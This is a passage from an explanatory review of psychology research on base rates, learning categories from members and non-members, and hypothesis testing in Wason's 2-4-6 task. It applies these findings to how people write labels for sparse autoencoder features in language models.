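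Feedback seems to explain much of the difference from the search experiments. Levari and colleagues didn't tell people whether their answers were right. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) repeated the dot experiment with and without feedback after each answer, using the midpoint of the color range as the correct boundary. The analysis covered 51 people, who each did both versions. When the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%, people called fewer dots blue if they received feedback and more if they didn't. Their d′ barely changed in either case.

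Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice how often they say no and compensate by saying yes more, while people with feedback say yes less because they notice that false alarms make up a growing share of their mistakes. Caruso and colleagues similarly found that feedback after every trial increased the shift toward saying no.

The widening is less reliable than the narrowing. In a second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, Lyu and colleagues found no widening in people who had done the version with feedback first. Caruso and colleagues describe studies of road hazards and blood cells in which removing feedback eliminated the conservative shift but didn't reliably produce the opposite one. *'Concept creep' in perceptions of mental illness* found that people's concept of mental illness widened only slightly as symptoms became rarer. Expertise may matter as well.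 In *Hip fracture or not?* (2023), novices became more willing to report fractures when fractures were rare, while experts became less willing to.

### Choosing the mix of examples

On a standard page of activating examples, every item belongs to the category. If labelers react to examples the way people react to feedback, such a page should make them too ready to say yes, and adding many non-activating examples should make them more cautious. But the experiments on rarity measured yes-or-no judgments, mostly about categories people already knew, so they only suggest what would happen to written labels.

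Medical training is a closer comparison, because students learn what a disease looks like from images that someone else chose. *Chest X-ray evaluation training* describes an experiment in which 103 medical students practiced on sets with either 30% or 70% normal X-rays. The researchers expected the mix to trade off *sensitivity* (the share of abnormal images that students identify) against *specificity* (the share of normal images that they identify). *What works in radiology education for medical students* (2024), a systematic review, reports that varying the mix produced this trade-off. *Interpretation difficulty of normal versus abnormal radiographs using a pediatric example* (Boutis, Cano and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier work in which students who practiced on more normal cases missed more fractures, and results were best when 50–70% of cases were abnormal.

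These results suggest that adding non-members can make learners more cautious without improving their ability to tell the categories apart. Which non-members they see may matter more. Boutis and colleagues collected 16,535 judgments of 234 children's ankle X-rays and found that normal images were easier on average, but some were among the hardest in the set. X-rays were harder when the child was younger or when they showed a secondary ossification center, a normal site of bone growth. The hard normal images resemble the close non-activating examples that a feature's labeler needs. According to the systematic review, showing students normal and diseased images for comparison could also help them recognize the normal ones.

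Showing labelers examples at the feature's true base rate would be useless. If the feature activates on 1 input in 10,000, twenty random inputs have only a 0.2% chance of including an activating one. A roughly even mix of activating examples and non-activating examples that closely resemble them seems a sensible starting point, although the best mix for X-rays may not be the best for feature labels.

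People will probably still show the bias if they are told the base rate. Fleck and Mitroff told participants before each set of trials how common targets would be, and Levari and colleagues warned people that targets would become less common, but both studies still found effects of rarity.

For the same reason, a hit rate from a balanced test may not hold when activating inputs are rare. In *The impact of image test bank construction on radiographic interpretation outcomes*, radiographers identified 87.1% of abnormal images in test sets with many abnormalities but 78.5% in sets that matched their clinical workload. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and they also increased false alarms.

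### Which error costs more

How cautious a rater should be depends on the base rate and on the cost of each error. To minimize the total expected cost, the rater should say yes when the expected cost of a miss exceeds that of a false alarm. With two normal curves of equal spread, the best criterion is

c = (1/d′) × ln[(1 − π)C_F / (πC_M)]

where C_F is the cost of a false alarm and C_M is the cost of a miss. For a rater with a d′ of 4 and a feature that activates on 1 input in 10,000, this gives:

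| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Best c | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 0.38 | 82% |
| 100 | 1.2 | 0.80 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.92 | 2% |

If a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, the best policy misses most of the activating inputs. It is therefore often reasonable to become more cautious about reporting rare targets, but not when a miss is very harmful.

Someone who wants to collect every text that activates a feature needs a label with high recall. They can run the texts that fit the label through the model and discard the false alarms, but they won't find the activating texts that the label left out. Someone who doesn't run the model and instead cites the label as evidence that the feature activated on a particular text needs high precision.

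People often reason in the other direction, from the feature to a behavior. Suppose a company labels a feature "deception" and uses its activation as an alarm. The feature is now the detector, so precision and recall swap meanings. To find every deceptive conversation, the company needs a detector with high recall, which means the feature must activate on nearly all of them. If the label is too broad, it covers kinds of deception that do not activate the feature, and the alarm will miss them.

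The company can cite an activation as evidence that deception occurred only if the detector has high precision, meaning that nearly all activations come from deceptive conversations. If the label is too narrow, the feature also activates on something else, perhaps stories about liars. The base-rate formula also applies here, with π as the share of deceptive conversations. If 1 conversation in 10,000 is deceptive, and the feature activates on 95% of those and 1% of the rest, more than 99% of the alarms will be false.

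## Laboratory experiments on learning categories with and without non-members

The X-ray studies varied how many normal images students saw, but every student saw some. To find out what non-members add, researchers have to compare people who see them with people who don't. Psychologists began doing this in the 1930s, mostly with invented categories of simple shapes. Because experimenters make up the rule for each category, they can work out exactly how much each example reveals about it.

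### Members, non-members or both

In 1933 Kenneth Smoke compared people who learned categories from members alone with people who saw both members and non-members. His categories had nonsense names and geometric rules, such as "dax" for a circle with one dot inside and another outside. People who saw both kinds of example learned no faster, but Smoke thought the non-members discouraged snap judgments.

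Carl Hovland pointed out in 1952 that comparing how well people learn from members and from non-members can be unfair, because a member usually carries more information. The cards in Bruner, Goodnow and Austin's 1956 book *A Study of Thinking* show how large the difference can be. Each card has four attributes (shape, color, number of figures and number of borders) with three possible values each, which makes 81 cards. If the rule requires a particular value on one or more attributes, as "red circles" does, there are 4⁴ − 1 = 255 possible rules, since each attribute can have any of three required values or none, and at least one attribute must matter. Seeing one member leaves only the 2⁴ − 1 = 15 rules that fit it, while seeing one non-member eliminates the 15 rules that fit it and leaves 240.

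Experimenters can remove this difference. If shapes are either red or blue and either large or small, and the rule names just one of those values, there are four possible rules. A large red member leaves "red" and "large", and a large red non-member leaves "blue" and "small", so either example rules out two of the four.

In 1953, Hovland and Weiss equated the information in members and non-members in this sense, and still found that people learned best from members alone and worst from non-members alone, with mixtures in between. Many people did work out the rule from non-members, but participants as a group did not use all the information in them.

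Bruner, Goodnow and Austin also observed that people were reluctant to use non-members, and their account of people's strategies helps explain why. One common strategy was to start with all the properties of the first member as the guess, then drop any property that a later member lacked. For rules like "red circles", this works without non-members because the guess is always the narrowest one that fits the members so far. It never covers a non-member, so seeing a non-member never changes it.

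The strategy fails for rules that contain "or". If the rule is "red or a circle", a red square and a green circle are both members but share neither color nor shape. A non-member is more useful here, because one green square with two borders shows that none of those three properties is enough for membership. Bruner and his colleagues found that people had trouble with such rules and kept looking for what the members shared. Features can have rules like this too. One neuron described earlier responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A labeler who looks for what all four share might settle on a label as broad as "text".

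People can get better at using non-members. In 1961 Freibergs and Tulving gave people a series of 20 problems to solve from members alone or from non-members alone. Both groups again received equal information. At first, people who saw only non-members almost always ran out of time, while those who saw only members usually succeeded. By the end of the series, the two groups performed about equally well.

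More recent experiments used pairs of objects instead of single examples. In *Classification with positive and negative equivalence constraints* (2007), Hammer, Hertz and colleagues showed people pairs from the same category or pairs from different categories. People used same-category pairs intuitively and found them much easier to use than different-category pairs, even when both kinds contained the same amount of information. In a later experiment by the same group, some adults did very well with different-category pairs while others did badly. Once the researchers explained how to use the pairs, everyone did well.

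Age also affects how well people learn from non-members. *The development of category learning strategies* (2009) describes a task in which two features of each object determined its category and two were irrelevant. Children aged 6 to 9½ learned from same-category pairs as well as older children and adults did, but only the older children and adults learned from different-category pairs. However, de Carvalho and Dautriche (2025) report in *20-month-olds can use negative evidence while learning word meanings* that even toddlers can use such evidence in a simpler task.

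Nearly all of these experiments compared learning from members alone with learning from non-members alone. They show that people are bad at using non-members at first, but they don't show that non-members are useless alongside members. Someone labeling a feature would see both activating and non-activating examples, so the relevant comparison is between members alone and members with non-members added.

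Few experiments compare learning a category with and without non-members. Lagarrigue and Thibaut (2025), in *Relation between dimensional distinctiveness and comparison format*, review several with young children and call the evidence "scarce and inconclusive". In their own task, children have to discover that a new word refers to a surface texture, although they tend to assume that new words refer to shapes. In an earlier experiment with similar objects, some children saw two objects called "dax", and others saw the same two along with a third that was "not a dax". Adding the third object made 4-year-olds less likely to choose by texture and 6-year-olds slightly more likely. In another study, with familiar objects, adding a non-member made no difference.

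Lagarrigue and Thibaut's own experiment, with 300 children aged 3 to 6, compared showing a second member with showing a non-member. Children who saw two members chose by texture, the relevant property, more often than those who saw one member and one non-member. If a page has room for only a few examples, replacing an activating example with a non-activating one may therefore make labels worse. But these were preschoolers, and the mistake they had to avoid was attending to the wrong property, not choosing too broad a category.

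### Which non-members help

The 81 cards let us calculate how much a non-member adds once the learner has seen a member. The first member leaves 15 possible rules. The number of rules a second card eliminates depends on how many of its four attributes differ from the first card's.

| Attributes that differ | Number of such cards | Rules left if the second card is a member | Rules left if it is a non-member |
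|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 24 | 3 | 12 |
| 3 | 32 | 1 | 14 |
| 4 | 16 | (impossible) | 15 |

A second member is most useful when it differs a lot from the first, because whatever the two don't share can't be part of the rule. A non-member helps most when it differs from the first member as little as possible. If a card with a single red circle and one border is a member, and the same card in green is not, then color must matter. A non-member that differs in every attribute eliminates no rules. Close non-members are uncommon, as only 8 of the other 80 cards differ from the first member in just one attribute, while 48 differ in three or four and would eliminate at most one rule as non-members.

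Patrick Winston built a computer program around this idea in 1970. It learned descriptions of structures made of toy blocks, such as an arch, in which two upright blocks support a third. Winston gave the program *near misses*, which are non-members that differ from a member in one or a few important ways. When he presented two uprights with the third block lying on the ground, the program added the requirement that the uprights support it. When he presented an arch whose uprights touched each other, it added the requirement that they not touch. Members broadened the description instead. When he presented an arch with a wedge on top in place of a brick, the program accepted a wider range of shapes there.

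A near miss works because few differences could explain why it is not a member. A pile of blocks that differs from an arch in ten ways leaves the learner to guess which of the ten matters. *Comparison processes in category learning* (2008), also by Hammer's group, argues that this is why comparing objects from the same category is usually far more informative in everyday life than comparing objects from different ones. For example, 32 objects might have five yes-or-no properties, two of which divide the objects into four categories of eight. Any property that differs within one of the 112 possible same-category pairs must be irrelevant. Of the 384 different-category pairs, only 32 differ in just one property and so identify a relevant one with certainty. A learner who sees pairs at random could reasonably conclude that different-category pairs aren't worth much attention.

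The selection of examples can also determine which mistakes people make. In 1972 Tennyson, Woolley and Merrill taught students to recognize trochaic meter, a rhythm in poetry in which a stressed syllable comes before an unstressed one. They varied three things:

- how hard the examples were, judged by how many people could classify them from a definition alone
- whether the members differed from one another in irrelevant ways
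- whether each member came with a non-member that resembled it in irrelevant ways

They predicted a particular kind of error for each selection, and the students made the predicted errors.

| Examples | Members | Non-members | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to hard | Varied | Matched to members | Mostly correct |
| Hard only | Varied | Not matched | Too broad |
| Easy only | Varied | Matched to members | Too narrow |
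| Easy to hard | Alike in an irrelevant way | Not matched | Based on the irrelevant property |

The third row is the closest to labeling from top-activating examples. Students who saw only clear-cut cases learned a category that was too narrow, even though they also saw well-matched non-members. This fits the argument in the theory section that only further members can show that a label is too narrow. If a feature's strongest activations are also its most clear-cut ones, adding non-activating examples would not fix this problem. The second row suggests that even varied activating examples can lead to a label that is too broad if the non-activating examples don't resemble them.

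Tennyson's *Effects of negative instances in concept acquisition using a verbal learning task* was a follow-up that used adverbs as the concept and tested 260 seventh-graders. Depending on the examples they saw, pupils again formed categories that were too broad, too narrow or mistaken, as predicted. Tennyson then removed the non-members from all six sets of examples and tested pupils on a second adverb task, and they answered at random.

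That is a much larger effect than Smoke found, and it probably overstates what non-members alone contribute, because removing them also gave pupils fewer sentences to study and broke up the matched pairs the lessons relied on. Still, learning to identify adverbs is more like labeling features than learning categories of colored shapes is. Many words look like adverbs but aren't ("friendly", for example), so a pupil who sees only adverbs could easily learn a rule such as "words ending in *-ly*".

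### Mixing examples from different categories

In another set of experiments, everyone sees the same examples and only the order changes. In *blocked* study, people see many members of one category before moving on to the next. In *interleaved* study, the categories alternate, so members of one category appear right next to members of another and serve as its non-members.

In *Learning Painting Styles*, Kang and Pashler (2012) had people study 72 paintings by three artists and then identify who had painted new ones. People did better when the artists were interleaved than when the paintings were blocked by artist, possibly because interleaving spreads out each artist's paintings over time, which is known to improve memory. To test this, they kept the paintings blocked by artist but added gaps between them. Neither the gaps nor showing all of an artist's paintings at once helped. This suggests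 that interleaving helps people learn by making the differences between artists easier to notice.

But interleaving does not always help. Carvalho and Goldstone (2013), in *Putting category learning in order*, tested it with blob-shaped "alien cells". All members of a category shared one section of their outline, which defined the category. In one set of categories, the blobs were also alike in most other respects, both within and between categories. In the other set, the blobs had nothing else in common, even within a category. Each of the 76 students studied three categories in a mostly blocked order and three in a mostly interleaved order, and then sorted 24 old blobs and 24 new ones.

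Students who studied the similar blobs did better on new ones after interleaving, while those who studied the dissimilar blobs did better after blocking. When categories look alike, the hard part is finding what separates them, and seeing a non-member right after a member helps. Seeing several members in a row helps more when they look nothing alike, because the hard part is then finding what they have in common. Carvalho and Goldstone left 15 of the 44 students in the similar-blob condition out of the analysis because they did no better than chance during training, so the evidence for that condition comes from a select group.

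They then repeated the experiment with the previous blob and its correct category still visible beside the new one. This version is more like a labeler's page, which shows all the examples at once. Interleaving still helped with similar categories, but the order no longer made a difference for dissimilar ones. A third experiment directly compared the two ways of presenting dissimilar blobs and again found an overall advantage for blocking.

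Blocking also works better for some verbal and relational rules. *What you learn is more than what you see*, a review of these experiments, describes one in which people who studied French words were better at recognizing a pronunciation rule in new words if they had seen the rule's examples together. *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences* recounts an experiment by Goldwater and colleagues in which people could sort images either by their colors or by a spatial relation among their parts. People who tended to look for rules found the spatial relation when most consecutive images came from the same category, but relied on the colors when the categories usually alternated. The order made no difference for people who tended to memorize examples.

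A page that contains only activating examples is an extreme form of blocked study. It should therefore help labelers find what varied inputs have in common, but it may also lead them to include details that don't matter. Carvalho and Goldstone report in *The sequence of study changes what is encoded during category learning* that after blocked study, people were sensitive to properties that had appeared often in a category but didn't distinguish it from others. They did not seem to be after interleaved study. If most of the top-activating examples for the "don't stop" feature came from song lyrics, a labeler might write "*don't stop* in song lyrics", which would be too narrow. Non-activating lyrics would show that lyrics alone aren't enough to activate the feature, but only an activating example from outside song lyrics would show that they aren't necessary.

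Recent work on faces supports using the closest non-members. Jacoby, Massey and Kellman (2024), in *Adaptively triggered comparisons enhance perceptual category learning*, summarize earlier research as showing that comparisons between categories help most when the categories are very similar, and may not help at all when they are dissimilar. They tested whether a program could use a learner's mistakes to choose the comparisons. Students learned the names of 22 men from varying photographs. In one group, whenever a student had confused the same two men twice, the program showed photographs of both side by side and asked which was, say, Alexander.

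These students needed significantly fewer trials to learn all the names than students who saw one face at a time (38 students in each group). The comparisons also worked better than the same number of comparisons that did not depend on the student's mistakes. The equivalent for feature labels would be to have the labeler draft a label, then show them inputs that fit the draft but don't activate the feature. But no one in these experiments wrote a label, so we can only guess whether the advantage would carry over.

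### Studying examples or guessing first

A labeler who reads examples with the activating ones already marked is learning by *observation*. In most laboratory experiments, people instead learn by *classification*, guessing each object's category and then finding out whether they were right. If people learn different things from the two methods, some of the results above may not apply to labelers.

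Levering and Kurtz argued in 2015 that people who learn by classifying look for whatever separates the categories and stop paying attention to other properties once they have found it, while people who learn by observing continue to learn what the members of each category are like. In *Acquiring complex concepts through classification versus observation*, Corral and Carpenter (2024) list two studies that favor observation, including Levering and Kurtz's, several that favor classification, and one that found no direct difference in learning.

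Corral and Carpenter's own experiments are closer to labeling than most, because the examples are short texts. People learned to tell descriptions of true experiments from descriptions of studies that only resembled them, for instance because the researchers had not assigned people to groups at random. Some people classified each description before seeing the answer, and others saw the answer immediately. In six experiments, with tests given between zero and seven days later, the two groups did equally well on new descriptions. Explaining why each description was or wasn't a true experiment generally did help. No one can give a labeler such an explanation for an unlabeled feature, but a close non-activating example can partly replace it by leaving few possible reasons why the feature activates on one text and not the other.

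The question people answer during training also matters. Hélie, Shamloo and Ell (2017), in *The effect of training methodology on knowledge representation in categorization*, trained 61 people on four categories of striped disks, A to D, which differed in how steeply the stripes were tilted. During training, people only had to distinguish A from B and C from D. One group answered questions like "A or B?" The other saw the same disks but answered questions like "Is this an A?", for which B's were non-members. Both groups did about equally well in training. Everyone then had to distinguish B from C for the first time, and only the group that had answered yes-or-no questions could do it.

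The likely explanation is that people in the "A or B?" group had learned only the boundary between each pair of categories, while the other group had learned what each category looked like. In a second experiment, with categories that are hard to describe in words, the type of question made no difference, and most people in both groups learned what the categories looked like.

A labeler could make the same mistake as the "A or B?" group. Suppose the feature activates on "don't stop" and "won't stop", and all the non-activating examples are phrases such as "bus stop" and "stop sign". The label "*stop* used as a verb" separates the two sets, but it also covers "please stop", which doesn't activate the feature. A label has to hold for every input, and it can still be too broad if the non-activating examples all resemble the activating ones in the same way.

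Non-members also differ from negative feedback. A non-member is an object outside the category, while negative feedback tells people that they answered wrongly, which can happen when they reject a member. Ashby and O'Brien (2007), in *The effects of positive versus negative feedback on information-integration category learning*, cite several studies in which people learned simple rules faster from feedback on their errors than from feedback on their correct answers. Bourne suggested that this may be because people in some of these studies heard "wrong" more often than "right" and so received more information. *The relative effectiveness of positive and negative information feedback* set out to test that suggestion. Ashby and O'Brien found that people generally needed both kinds of feedback to learn categories without an easily stated rule. All of these experiments varied the feedback people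 received, not the objects they saw, so they are not evidence for or against showing labelers non-activating examples.

### When a non-member makes a category wider

In learning by elimination, a non-member rules out only the labels that cover it. But people also consider why someone chose to show them that example.

Learning that something lacks a property normally makes people less willing to extend that property from one thing to another. In three experiments reported in *How do people learn from negative evidence?*, Voorspoels, Navarro and colleagues (2015) found cases in which it made people more willing. In *Gricean maxims influence inductive inference with negative observations*, for example, people learned that Mozart's music has a certain property and judged how likely it was that Metallica's music has it too. On its own, the fact about Mozart might suggest a property of classical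 music. If people also learn that a sound that isn't music lacks the property, they may conclude that the property belongs to music in general, including Metallica's.

In the third experiment, a negative fact made people more willing to generalize only when they believed that someone helpful had selected the facts, not when they believed that the facts were a random sample. *Accentuate the negative* reports a similar pattern in 98 children aged 3 to 5, who generalized more after negative evidence than after positive evidence, but only when the experimenter said that she had chosen it deliberately. An earlier set of experiments, *Negative evidence and inductive generalisation* (2007), also found that both children and adults generalized more readily from a positive example when it came with a negative one. For the claim that all ravens are black, a negative example would be a bird that is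 neither a raven nor black.

This could cause a problem for randomly selected non-activating examples. Suppose a labeler sees several passages with "don't stop" and then a non-activating passage about wheat prices. If the labeler uses the wheat passage only to rule out labels, it neither helps nor misleads them. But a labeler who assumes that someone picked it to be helpful might reason that the feature's limit lies somewhere between "don't stop" and wheat prices, and choose a broad label like "commands and refusals". With "bus stop" as the non-activating example, the same assumption would lead to a narrow label. Telling labelers how the examples were selected would probably help, since this removed the effect in the experiment. But no one seems to have tested this with feature labels, and the people in these studies judged single statements rather than writing descriptions.

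### From sorting shapes to describing features

In many of these experiments, people know in advance which properties might matter. The 81 cards vary in only four properties, and a participant could in principle list all 255 rules. A labeler who reads twenty passages of text doesn't know the possible properties in advance. The relevant one might be a word, a grammatical construction, a topic, a tone or a position in the sentence. This should make non-activating examples more valuable, because more wrong labels will fit the activating ones. They are also harder to choose, because an example that is close to the activating ones in meaning may be distant in grammar.

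The experimenter's categories also have definite rules, and the examples always follow them. A feature may not have a rule that anyone can state, and whether an input counts as activating depends on a threshold. If "bus stop" activates a feature at a tenth of the strength of "don't stop", it could appear as a non-member on one page and as a member on another page with a lower threshold. People in these experiments could safely treat non-members as certain, but a labeler who did the same with "bus stop" might write a label that is too narrow.

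The largest difference is that labelers write descriptions, whereas most participants in these experiments sorted new objects and the researchers counted how many they got right. People can sort well without being able to say how they do it. In 1920 Clark Hull taught people to sort Chinese-style characters by a shared component, and found that some people could do this without being able to define the component. Jacoby and colleagues likewise note that the details that distinguish one unfamiliar face from another are often hard to put into words. Non-activating examples could therefore make labelers better at predicting when a feature activates without improving the labels they write.

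## Experiments on how people test their own guesses

In the experiments so far, someone else usually chose the examples, but a labeler with live testing chooses which texts to try. Since 1960, psychologists have studied how people make this kind of choice, mostly with a number puzzle.

### The 2-4-6 task

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a simple rule and asked them to discover it. Each student wrote down another set of three numbers (a *triple*) with a reason for choosing it, and Wason said whether it fit. Students could test as many as they liked before announcing a rule. If the rule was wrong, Wason told them so and they carried on, for up to 45 minutes.

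Wason's rule was "three numbers in increasing order". Only six students got it right the first time they announced a rule, and 22 announced a wrong one, most often that the numbers go up by two. One student tested 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5, learned that all four fit, and announced that "two is added each time". Every triple that goes up by two is also in increasing order, so more tests like these could not have revealed her mistake. She needed a triple that broke her rule but fit Wason's, such as 2-4-7. She eventually tried 1-4-9 and solved the puzzle after 17 minutes.

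Triples that broke Wason's rule could not expose her mistake either. Wason points out that learning 6-4-2 doesn't fit his rule is no evidence against "increasing by two", because "increasing by two" also excludes it.

The six students who got the rule right on their first try tested an average of 8.0 triples before announcing it, while the 22 others tested an average of 3.7 before their first wrong announcement. Being told they were wrong helped many of the others, and ten of them got the rule right on their second try. But three students reworded a rule that Wason had just rejected. One replaced "the central figure is the mean of the two external ones" with a rule that adds the difference between the first two numbers to the second to get the third, which describes the same triples. A person labeling features could also reword a wrong label without changing its meaning, and would have nobody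 to tell them that the first version was wrong.

### Which tests can expose which mistake

People tend to test a guess on cases that they expect to fit it. Klayman and Ha (1987) call this habit the *positive test strategy* in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*. They argue that it can be a good way to find out that a guess is wrong, depending on how the guess relates to the truth, although psychologists had often described it as a bias toward confirming one's beliefs.

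The table applies their analysis to someone who guesses "increasing by two" and to the invented feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't".

| The guess is | True number rule | Triple that exposes the error | Label for the feature | Input that exposes the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | increasing numbers | 2-4-7 | "*stop* after *don't*" | "won't stop" |
| Too broad | consecutive even numbers | 1-3-5 | "the word *stop*" | "bus stop" |
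| Partly overlapping | three even numbers | 1-3-5 or 4-6-2 | "*stop* in commands" | "please stop" or "I won't stop" |

Only cases outside a guess can show that it is too narrow, and only cases inside it can show that it is too broad. When the guess and the true rule partly overlap, both kinds of test can find errors, but different ones. For example, suppose a feature labeled "*stop* in commands" activates on "I won't stop" but not on "please stop". Testing outside the label can find the first error, a miss, and testing inside it can find the second, a false alarm.

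Live testing can therefore expose a label that is too broad even if the labeler only tests inputs that fit it, as long as those inputs vary. A labeler who thinks a feature responds to the word *stop* and types "don't stop now", "please don't stop" and "we won't stop" will see the feature activate every time. The student who tested 8-10-12, 14-16-18 and 20-22-24 had the same problem. If the rule had been "consecutive even numbers", all three triples would have fit, and only her fourth, 1-3-5, would have shown that her guess was too broad. The labeler also has to check that the feature activates on the word in question, because another word in the sentence might activate it.

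Labels that are too narrow are harder to correct this way. Wason chose 2-4-6 because it suggests rules that are narrower than the real one. A page of top-activating examples can also happen to suggest a label that is too narrow. A labeler who has written "*stop* after *don't*" may then confirm it with more examples of "don't stop". Lin's test of words beginning with "z" was also a positive test, so it had the same limit.

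### Whether rarity justifies testing expected positives

Klayman and Ha defend the positive test strategy for properties that are rare. Suppose that a label covers about as many inputs as the feature activates on. It then has as many false alarms as misses. The false alarms are all among the few inputs that the label covers, while the misses are scattered among all the others. If π is the feature's base rate, an input that fits the label is

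(1 − π) / π

times as likely to expose an error as a random input that doesn't. For a feature that activates on 1 input in 10,000, the ratio is 9,999.

Klayman and Ha make a similar comparison for people who start from cases they already know to be positive or negative. For a feature, a person takes an example known to be activating or non-activating and asks whether the label covers it. The next table shows how likely one check of each kind is to expose an error in each of three possible labels for a feature with the same base rate. The first has a precision and recall of 0.9, the second has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.6, and the third has a precision of 0.1 and a recall of 1.

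| Check | Error it can expose | About the right size | Too narrow | Too broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run a random input that fits the label | false alarm | 10% | 0 | 90% |
| Run a random input that doesn't fit the label | miss | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 25,000 | 0 |
| Read a random activating example | miss | 10% | 40% | 0 |
| Read a random non-activating example | false alarm | 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 1 in 1,100 |

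The first and third checks are by far the most efficient, and they complement each other. A labeler can do the first with live testing. The third requires a random sample of activating examples, which a page of the strongest ones doesn't provide.

Positive tests can be insufficient even when a rule is rare. Wason's rule was fairly rare, since only about one in six triples of different numbers is in increasing order, but positive tests failed because the students' guesses were much narrower than the rule. Random tests would help a labeler less than they would have helped those students. A random triple had roughly a one in six chance of proving "increasing by two" wrong, while a random text has a 1 in 25,000 chance of showing that the narrow label in the table is wrong.

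Perfors and Navarro (2009), in *Confirmation bias is rational when hypotheses are sparse*, extend the defense to people who have thought of only a few of the possible rules. Ideally, half of the remaining rules would predict yes for a test and half would predict no. But if most rules are *sparse*, meaning that each covers only a small share of cases, most of them predict no for almost any test. Choosing a case that fits one's own guesses makes a yes more likely, and a yes eliminates far more rules than a no.

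Perfors and Navarro simulated a learner that could consider only seven rules at a time, out of 128 random rules that each covered about a fifth of the cases. The learner eliminated rules faster by testing expected positives than by testing expected negatives. The researchers also asked 16 people to list rules for picking out numbers between 1 and 1,000. Of the rules that at least two people listed, 83% covered a fifth of the numbers or fewer, which suggests that the rules people think of are sparse.

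SAE features are much sparser still, so the argument applies even more strongly to them when the labeler knows nothing about the feature, since finding a single activating input would eliminate nearly every possible label. But a labeler who has seen a page of activating examples can already eliminate those labels. Every label that fits the page covers "don't stop", so typing another "don't stop" eliminates none of them.

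The argument also assumes that the rules are independent, and Perfors and Navarro acknowledge that people can sometimes do better when they aren't. Labels for the same feature are often nested. For example, "*stop* after *don't*" is a narrower case of "the word *stop*". Any input that fits the narrowest label also fits the broader ones, so it can't help a labeler choose between them. The rarity argument is therefore a good reason to look for activating inputs first, but a weak reason to keep testing the same kind of input afterward.

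People take rarity into account to some extent. In *People are sensitive to hypothesis sparsity during category discrimination*, Langsford, Hendrickson and colleagues (2014) had 180 people sort drawings of plankton into two kinds. Participants could ask for labeled examples of either kind, and the most popular strategy was always to ask for equal numbers of each. When one kind made up only a quarter of the drawings, more people preferred to ask for that kind, even if it was the one they were not supposed to harvest. This shift was statistically significant only in the highest-scoring trials. In *Sensitivity to hypothesis size during information search*, Hendrickson, Navarro and Perfors (2016) found that people asked for less positive evidence when the possible categories were larger.

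### Getting people to test more widely

In 1980 Tweney and six colleagues improved performance on Wason's puzzle by asking people to find two rules. The experimenter called each triple people tested "DAX" if its numbers were increasing and "MED" otherwise. About 60% of people got the rule right on their first announcement, compared with about 20% in the standard version.

These people still used the positive test strategy. According to Klayman and Ha, they ran even fewer tests that they expected to fail, but they had two guesses and ran positive tests of each. Someone who thinks that DAX triples go up by two might propose 2-4-7 as an example of MED. The answer "DAX" then shows that the guess about DAX was too narrow.

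The unfamiliar names don't seem to matter. Ball and Gale (2006), in *Dual-goal facilitation in Wason's 2-4-6 task*, found that asking for two rules also helped when the answers were "fits" and "does not fit". In their analysis, the benefit depended on whether people tried at least one descending triple.

Showing people a descending triple can help too, but the choice of triple matters. Gale and Ball (2012), in *Contrast class cues and performance facilitation in a hypothesis-testing task*, gave people one example of MED alongside 2-4-6. Branchini, Bianchi and Burro (2025), in *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task*, summarize the results:

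| Example of MED | Difference from 2-4-6 | Approximate success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6-4-2 | direction only | 75% |
| 9-8-1 | direction, spacing and the numbers themselves | 34% |
| 4-4-4 | all three numbers are equal | 20% |

This is some of the clearest evidence that a close non-member can help people more than a distant one. The result is also surprising, because 6-4-2 can't rule out "increasing by two", the kind of narrow guess people usually make. 6-4-2 probably helped by drawing people's attention to direction, which they could then explore with further tests.

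A close non-activating example might help a labeler in the same way. Suppose the labeler has written "*stop* after *don't*" and sees that "do stop" doesn't activate the feature. This fits the label, but it could make the labeler think about negation and try "won't stop". If that activates the feature, the label is too narrow. Used only to rule labels out, non-activating examples can correct only labels that are too broad. If they also suggest what to test next, they could help correct labels that are too narrow. However, Gale and Ball knew the rule when they chose 6-4-2, whereas nobody knows in advance which property of "don't stop" activates a feature.

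People can also learn to come up with such contrasts themselves. Branchini and colleagues gave 180 people up to three attempts at the original puzzle. A third of them had learned to list the properties of an example, write down the opposite of each one, and use the opposites to make new triples. In this group, 78% found the rule, compared with 37% of those who had no training and 38% of those who had learned to list the properties and make triples from them without using opposites.

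The people who used opposites were more likely to try a descending triple than those without training. They also tested fewer triples before each announcement, so the number of tests doesn't explain their success. But opposites are easy to find for triples, because a triple has few properties to list and the opposite of "increasing" is obvious. A labeler could remove the negation from "don't stop" or replace the verb "stop" with the noun, but the opposite of a song lyric is less clear.

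General advice to look for counterexamples seems less reliable. Branchini and colleagues review experiments by Gorman and colleagues in which telling people to try to prove themselves wrong helped in a card game. In the number puzzle, it helped only in the two-rule version. People may also need to know what to vary.

Another option is for someone else to test the label. Farris and Revlin (1989), in *Sensible reasoning in two tasks*, found that students consistently tried to disprove hypotheses when they only had to evaluate them, but used a different strategy when they also had to come up with them. This suggests that a second person might test a label more critically than the person who wrote it, though the experiment did not involve features.

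### What live testing can replace

A labeler who suspects that a label is too broad can test it live instead of using a prepared set of non-activating examples. To check whether the word "stop" is enough to activate the feature, the labeler can type "bus stop" and see the result in seconds, without searching through thousands of random texts. The labeler also sees how strongly the feature activates, while Wason's students heard only yes or no. A weak activation on "won't stop" may be a reason to try other negations.

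A labeling tool could borrow from the two-rule puzzle by asking for a second label that describes similar inputs that don't activate the feature. For the "stop" feature, a labeler might write "*stop* as a noun". Testing "please stop", which neither label covers, would then show that the second label is incomplete. Nobody in these experiments labeled a feature, so we don't know whether this would improve labels. A later section covers experts who did label features with live testing.

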